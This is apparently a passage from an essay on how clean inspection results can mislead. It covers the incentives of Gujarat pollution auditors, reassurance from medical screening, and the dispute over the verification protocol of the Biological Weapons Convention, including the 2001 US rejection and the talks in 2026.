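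False passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

| Readings for all pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Actually over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Reported as over the limit | 16% | 33% |
| Share of passes that were actually over the limit | 34% | 8% |

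The last row follows from Duflo and colleagues' averages if auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. Under the old system, a reading that passed had a 34% chance of being in breach, compared with 44% for all readings. Under the new system, the chance was 8% for a reading that passed, compared with 39% for all readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. A few very high readings at the other factories contributed to this estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

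Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because owners of factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

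The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes.

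The factories in Gujarat had not concealed their pollution well, since a second team with the same equipment could find it. Changing the auditors' incentives therefore solved most of the problem. The same change would help much less against violators who can fool an honest inspector. The IAEA's inspectors did not depend on Iraq for fees, but they still missed its secret nuclear programme.

Rechecks can help tell these failures apart. If a second inspector uses the same method soon afterwards and finds a breach, the first was probably careless or corrupt. If both inspectors pass a party that a whistleblower later exposes, the method is probably too weak, and better-paid inspectors would miss the breach too.

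Honest auditors can also mislead people by following a poor standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of DNA analysis software, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit makes an inadequate system look credible. It cites studies of New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which found that an audit could satisfy the law without fully assessing whether a tool was biased. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a central pool of fees would not correct a poor standard.

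### How often people relax

There is little direct evidence that people drop precautions after a clean result, and much of it comes from medicine. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people who learned they had bowel cancer after an earlier screening test came back negative. They had trusted the negative result and described it as "an all clear". On reflection, some remembered instructions in the screening materials to keep watching for symptoms.

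These interviews show that people can misread a clean result even when it comes with a warning. They do not show how common this is, because the researchers spoke only to people who later turned out to have cancer. They also cannot show whether these people would have seen a doctor sooner without the test.

In the focus groups in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, many participants thought that a negative result would not affect their own behaviour but might make other people slower to seek help. Some admitted that they might play down symptoms for a while, though not if the symptoms persisted. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* cites women who developed breast cancer after a clear mammogram and partly blamed that reassurance for their delay in seeing a doctor. Their accounts are closer to real behaviour than the focus groups' predictions, but people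 looking back on a late diagnosis may overestimate the test's influence.

The evidence from Covid testing is weaker still. *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England* found that people worried a negative result would make others careless, but it did not measure whether anyone became less careful.

Better evidence of a change in behaviour comes from the American taxpayers who reported less income after an audit that found nothing. But they were the people being inspected, and false assurance concerns people who rely on an inspection of someone else. A more direct test would be to show a certificate to a random half of a group of buyers and count how many in each half still inspected the factory themselves.

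### Better ways to report a clean result

The simplest remedy is to state what the inspectors did not test. In the invented example, the certificate would state that the check finds about 80% of unconcealed breaches and no concealed ones. A factory's certificate could include the dates of the visits, whether the owner knew about them in advance, and whether inspectors tried the emergency exits. The bowel cancer patients' experience suggests that this information belongs beside the result, because people may overlook or forget a separate warning.

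Publishing the full report would let others judge the inspection. The groups that complained about RINA asked for this, and it might have settled whether anyone from RI&CA had entered the building.

Auditors can also grade their results, as Brundage and colleagues propose with their AI Assurance Levels. A grade is easier to remember than a list of exclusions, but someone who has not read the definitions could easily take "level 1" to be the best grade. A company's advertisements may also mention only that it passed an audit.

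Results should also expire. If RINA is right that conditions at Ali Enterprises changed within two months of the audit, the certificate was out of date almost as soon as the factory received it. If each compliant factory had a 5% chance of lapsing every month, about 14% of certified factories would have lapsed after three months and 46% after a year. A shorter expiry period limits this error, but it doesn't help with a breach that inspectors would miss again at the next visit. Frequent renewals also cost more, which may tempt certifiers to inspect less thoroughly each time.

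None of these remedies makes a check better at finding concealed breaches, so people who rely on its results still need other precautions. They can safely relax only the precautions against breaches the check would probably have found. A customer might reasonably stop rechecking the bookkeeping of a supplier that has passed, but should keep making surprise visits and listening to the supplier's workers. In a clothing factory, fire doors that nobody can lock from the outside would protect the workers even without an audit.

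## The dispute over inspecting biological facilities

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan for biological weapons inspections, partly because it expected inspections that found no violations to mislead people. More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments at the talks had just backed the draft as the basis for an agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can do little except ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

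The Soviet Union joined the convention at the start and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from defectors.

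### What the draft contained

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol, an additional treaty that would let members check on each other. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) defended the result in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* by comparing it with the convention alone.

| | Convention alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information about facilities | Patchy yearly reports | Compulsory declarations |
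| Checks on that information | None | Analysis by permanent staff, and short visits to randomly chosen sites |
| Gaps and contradictions | No procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit |
| Suspected breaches | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Investigations of facilities and of suspected attacks |
| National law | No duty to make breaches a crime | Criminal penalties and controls on transfers |

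Members would have had to declare only their most relevant sites, such as biodefence facilities, high-containment laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and certain production plants. National surveys suggested this would mean 30 to 50 sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together.

A random visit would have involved a team of up to four people for at most two days, and no country would have received more than seven such visits a year. Pearson and colleagues assumed that teams would visit 3.6% of 2,500 declared sites worldwide each year, so the average site would wait about 28 years for a visit. Investigations could have gone much further, but Pearson and colleagues expected them to be extremely rare because each would amount to a public accusation.

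### The American objections

Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, announced the American decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001 (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). He argued that methods designed for chemical weapons would not work for biology. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

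Under the draft, members would declare a selection of these sites that Mahley considered almost random, and visitors would then see a random selection of the declared ones. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also be in the countries least likely to be making weapons, because those countries had most of the biological facilities. Mahley concluded that the visits would deter nobody, but could expose business secrets and details of American defences against biological attack.

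In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September and while the source of a series of anthrax attacks was still unknown, the US government hardened its case against the protocol. In *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (Bolton 2001), John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed out that violators would not declare their secret sites. He said the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor" and lull everyone else into "a false sense of security", and he asked whether such an agreement was really "better than nothing".

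If the visits merely failed to catch or deter violators, they would waste some money and effort. They would be worse than nothing only if they also exposed important secrets, made other countries less vigilant or protected violators from pressure. The American statements combined these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

### Would visits have caught a violator?

Mahley put the number of sites in the thousands, and Pearson and colleagues replied with their surveys, which put it in the tens. Both figures could be right, because Mahley was counting every site that could do weapons work, while Pearson and colleagues were counting only those that a government would have to declare.

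An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a country has 5,000 sites that could do weapons work, declares 50 of them, and receives seven random visits a year to the declared sites. If it hides a weapons programme at one of those 50, inspectors have a 14% chance of visiting that site in a given year. If a visit exposes the programme one time in ten, the chance of detection is 1.4% a year, or about 13% over ten years. If the programme is at one of the other 4,950 sites, random visits will never find it.

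Pearson and colleagues largely conceded this. They wrote that the visits were meant to check that declarations were consistent, not to catch members cheating, and that the negotiators' mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity. This is a fair answer to the charge that the draft failed to fulfil its mandate, but it does not make the visits better at finding weapons.

Mahley went too far in the other direction, however, by claiming that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful information. In January 1991, after a senior Soviet scientist had defected, American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work, but the visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. By Bolton's own account, Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until pressure from UN inspectors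 and the looming defection of an official forced it to admit one. Bolton stressed that the inspectors still could not fully dismantle the programme, but they had clearly learned something useful.

In both cases the inspectors had far more information to guide them than a random draw would provide, and in Iraq they had powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war. These cases are therefore better evidence for the protocol's investigations than for its random visits.

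### Would visits have deterred one?

Pearson and colleagues rated the deterrent effect of each part of the protocol. They rated random visits and clarification visits "good", declarations "moderate" and investigations "high". These were their own judgements, made without data on how violators would behave. They argued mainly that a state could never be completely certain of hiding forbidden work from a visiting team.

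Uncertainty alone is not enough to deter a state that badly wants the weapons. In the invented example, a 13% chance of exposure over ten years makes cheating not worth the risk only if the harm from exposure would be nearly seven times the benefit the state hoped to gain. The state could also avoid the risk by using a site it had not declared.

A violator that moved its programme away from the sites that governments had to declare might have to build and staff another laboratory in secret, because those sites were often the best equipped for handling dangerous germs. If the new laboratory also met the criteria for declaration, hiding it would itself be a breach.

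Requiring states to declare their biological facilities could make a violation much easier to prove. The convention bans materials and equipment according to their purpose, as CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, so the same fermenter can be legal in a vaccine programme and illegal in a weapons programme. If a defector revealed an undeclared high-containment laboratory, accusers would not have to prove what it was for, because the failure to declare it would itself be a breach. The IAEA's board relied on a breach of this kind against North Korea in 1993.

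Mahley accepted this reasoning for chemical plants, where a missing declaration would raise suspicion by itself. But he objected that the draft protocol left many biological sites legitimately undeclared, and that a violator could do significant work in them. The protocol would therefore have hindered a large programme that needed special laboratories and production plants, as the Soviet one did, much more than a small programme in ordinary buildings.

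Pearson and colleagues added that a state planning to make weapons would probably not join the protocol. Staying out would then be a warning sign, although a weaker one if the United States stayed out too. The Soviet Union readily joined the convention it was going to violate, which also counts against their prediction.

Pearson and colleagues answered the charge that visits would go mainly to innocent countries by saying that no government would accept a system aimed only at suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same feature, with routine inspections directly affecting fewer than 40% of its members. This explains why negotiators had to spread the visits widely, but inspectors would learn little about North Korea by visiting a Danish vaccine plant. Such a visit may correct a faulty declaration, which is worth little when a few concealed programmes account for most of the danger.

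### One strand in a web

The defenders' best argument was that nobody expected the protocol to stop biological weapons by itself. Pearson and colleagues described a "web of deterrence" with four strands: a strong ban, controls on dangerous germs, protective measures such as vaccines, and a determined response to any attack or threat. Together these might persuade a government that biological weapons would be of little use, would probably be discovered and would bring a heavy penalty.

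The protocol would have directly strengthened the ban and the controls by requiring every member to make biological weapons work a crime and to review its rules on transferring germs and equipment. Those duties would have helped against terrorists, whom visits to declared laboratories were unlikely to catch.

James Leonard, a former US ambassador, took a similar view before a House subcommittee on 10 July 2001. He acknowledged that the protocol was clearly imperfect but said that completing it would improve American security, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

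Mahley did not dispute the idea of a web, and at the same hearing he called the available tools complementary and said that none should be weakened. The disagreement was over whether the protocol would damage the other tools. Some governments at the talks wanted to abolish the export controls that the United States and its allies coordinated, and Mahley feared that the protocol would help them do so. Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft did not include this demand and instead required every member to regulate such exports. Judging by the July 2001 text, their argument seems stronger, although governments could have revived the demand once the protocol was in force.

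### Would others have lowered their guard?

The US ambassador in London claimed in a newspaper letter that the protocol would make people complacent, and Bolton repeated the claim in November. Mahley had not made it in his July statement, three days before the letter. Neither Bolton nor the ambassador, in the passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, gave an example of a government that had become complacent because of weak inspections.

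Bolton's speech is evidence against the claim, at least for the United States. In it, he accused Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya of having biological weapons programmes although all four belonged to the convention, so their promises had evidently not reassured the US government. When a journalist asked whether the United States would use the convention's procedures to clarify its accusations, Bolton answered that its information was already "sufficient". A government that trusted its own intelligence so much, and thought so little of the visits, was unlikely to stop spying because a visiting team had found nothing.

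Pearson and colleagues likewise expected that signing would not change any country's intelligence priorities. Membership of the convention is an imperfect test of that prediction because the convention does not produce findings that a country is complying. The nuclear inspections that missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 are a closer parallel, and some governments may have worried less about Iraq because of them.

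Countries without large intelligence services would probably have relied on the visits more than the United States would have, but they also had fewer precautions of their own to drop. The more realistic danger was that legislators would cite clean visits as a reason to spend less on vaccines or disease surveillance. Nobody in the debate showed that this had happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been sending out inspectors for four years.

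The "safe harbor" argument is stronger because it holds even if the United States is not fooled. An accused government could show a clean report to countries that were deciding whether to support sanctions, some of which already distrusted American evidence. But the protocol could also have helped the accusers, since a contradiction found by international staff would have been harder to dismiss as American propaganda. Which effect would have been larger depends on how often visits to guilty states would have turned up contradictions, which nobody knew.

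American intelligence was also less reliable than Bolton thought. He said that the existence of Iraq's biological weapons programme was "beyond dispute", but Iraq had suspended it by 1996. Pearson and colleagues had warned that governments without declarations to examine would have to rely on press reports and worst-case estimates. Random visits alone would hardly have cleared Iraq, given its history of concealment, but they might have eased milder suspicions about countries with less to explain.

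### How much would visitors learn?

Mahley worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can show a competitor how to produce more cheaply. If a company concealed anything to protect itself, a rival or a hostile government might claim that it was hiding weapons work.

Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration already made about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with a maximum of seven random visits under the protocol. This shows that the visits would have taken up little of the industry's time. The comparison is less relevant to concerns about secrecy, because the agency's inspectors work for the American government, while an international team might include citizens of a rival state.

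The practice visits are better evidence. Between 1996 and 2000, governments submitted 11 papers on practice visits to vaccine plants, drug companies and other facilities, and Pearson and colleagues report that the visits showed minimal risk to secrets. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not sacrificed sensitive information. He was confident that the United States could protect its biological facilities equally well by the time a protocol was in place.

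However, only two of the 11 papers concerned biodefence facilities, and friendly visitors on a trial run may not try hard to learn secrets. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country at the talks, so it had the most to lose if the trials were misleading.

The United States' efforts to protect that programme also weakened the draft. American negotiators succeeded in reducing the number of biodefence and production sites subject to declarations and visits. Mahley then complained that the exclusions would let a violator hide significant work, while fuller declarations would put too many secrets at risk. Pearson and colleagues said the United States had created this problem itself. Mahley's position fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that inspections can reveal too much for a deal to be possible, but he offered no evidence that this was true here.

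### After the rejection

Pearson and colleagues urged the other governments to adopt the protocol without the United States, which they hoped would join during the years needed to collect the required 65 ratifications. The other governments did not adopt it. Bolton said that many of them had privately described the draft as "flawed", which may be true but is impossible to check. They may also have seen little point in an inspection system that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

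In November 2001, Bolton proposed several alternatives to the draft protocol. He wanted members to make biological weapons work a crime under national law, tighten laboratory security, and accept international investigators after a suspicious outbreak if the UN secretary-general called for them. He said the draft contained almost none of this. He was wrong about criminal law, which the draft covered, and about investigations, which were one of its central parts.

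The review conference broke up that December after the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. When it resumed a year later, members settled for annual meetings where they could only discuss subjects such as national laws, laboratory security and disease surveillance. Pearson and colleagues had predicted that any new American proposal would be "dead on arrival", but these subjects were quite close to Bolton's list. In 2004 the Security Council required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain biological weapons. Part of what the protocol would have provided was therefore in place, but without any visits to facilities.

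Pearson and colleagues were more accurate about verification. They expected no new opportunity for another decade, and it took two. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, said the conference broke a "21-year-old deadlock" by creating a working group that could discuss verification again.

### The talks in December 2026

The working group is not negotiating anything like the protocol of 2001. According to CBW Events, there was a clear consensus among delegates in February 2026 that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another group, open to all members, to study compliance and verification. They disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include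 the article that promises cooperation on peaceful biology.

Delegations also argued over whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures". Some held that no effective verification system could be voluntary, while others wanted to explore voluntary measures alongside a core of binding ones. CBW Events reported that in August the United States was still raising questions about the phrase, although delegates agreed on nearly all the other details of what the new group might discuss.

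The rest of the package may be harder to settle. The working group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as deeply contested, much as they were in 2001. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft, and any member can block it because the group works by consensus. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

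The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a message to the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, and warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). If he is right, small programmes in ordinary buildings, which the 2001 protocol would have been worst at finding, are a bigger problem now than they were then.

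The convention's 189 members are to meet from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 review conference. If the working group agrees on its report, its chair wants the conference to put the decisions into effect at once, because they might otherwise have to wait for the next conference in 2032. Even if the conference does so, members would only be starting to discuss what inspectors might do.

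Some individual delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better if the group fails. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That could provide a way to investigate suspected attacks, but it would do little to find unused weapons.
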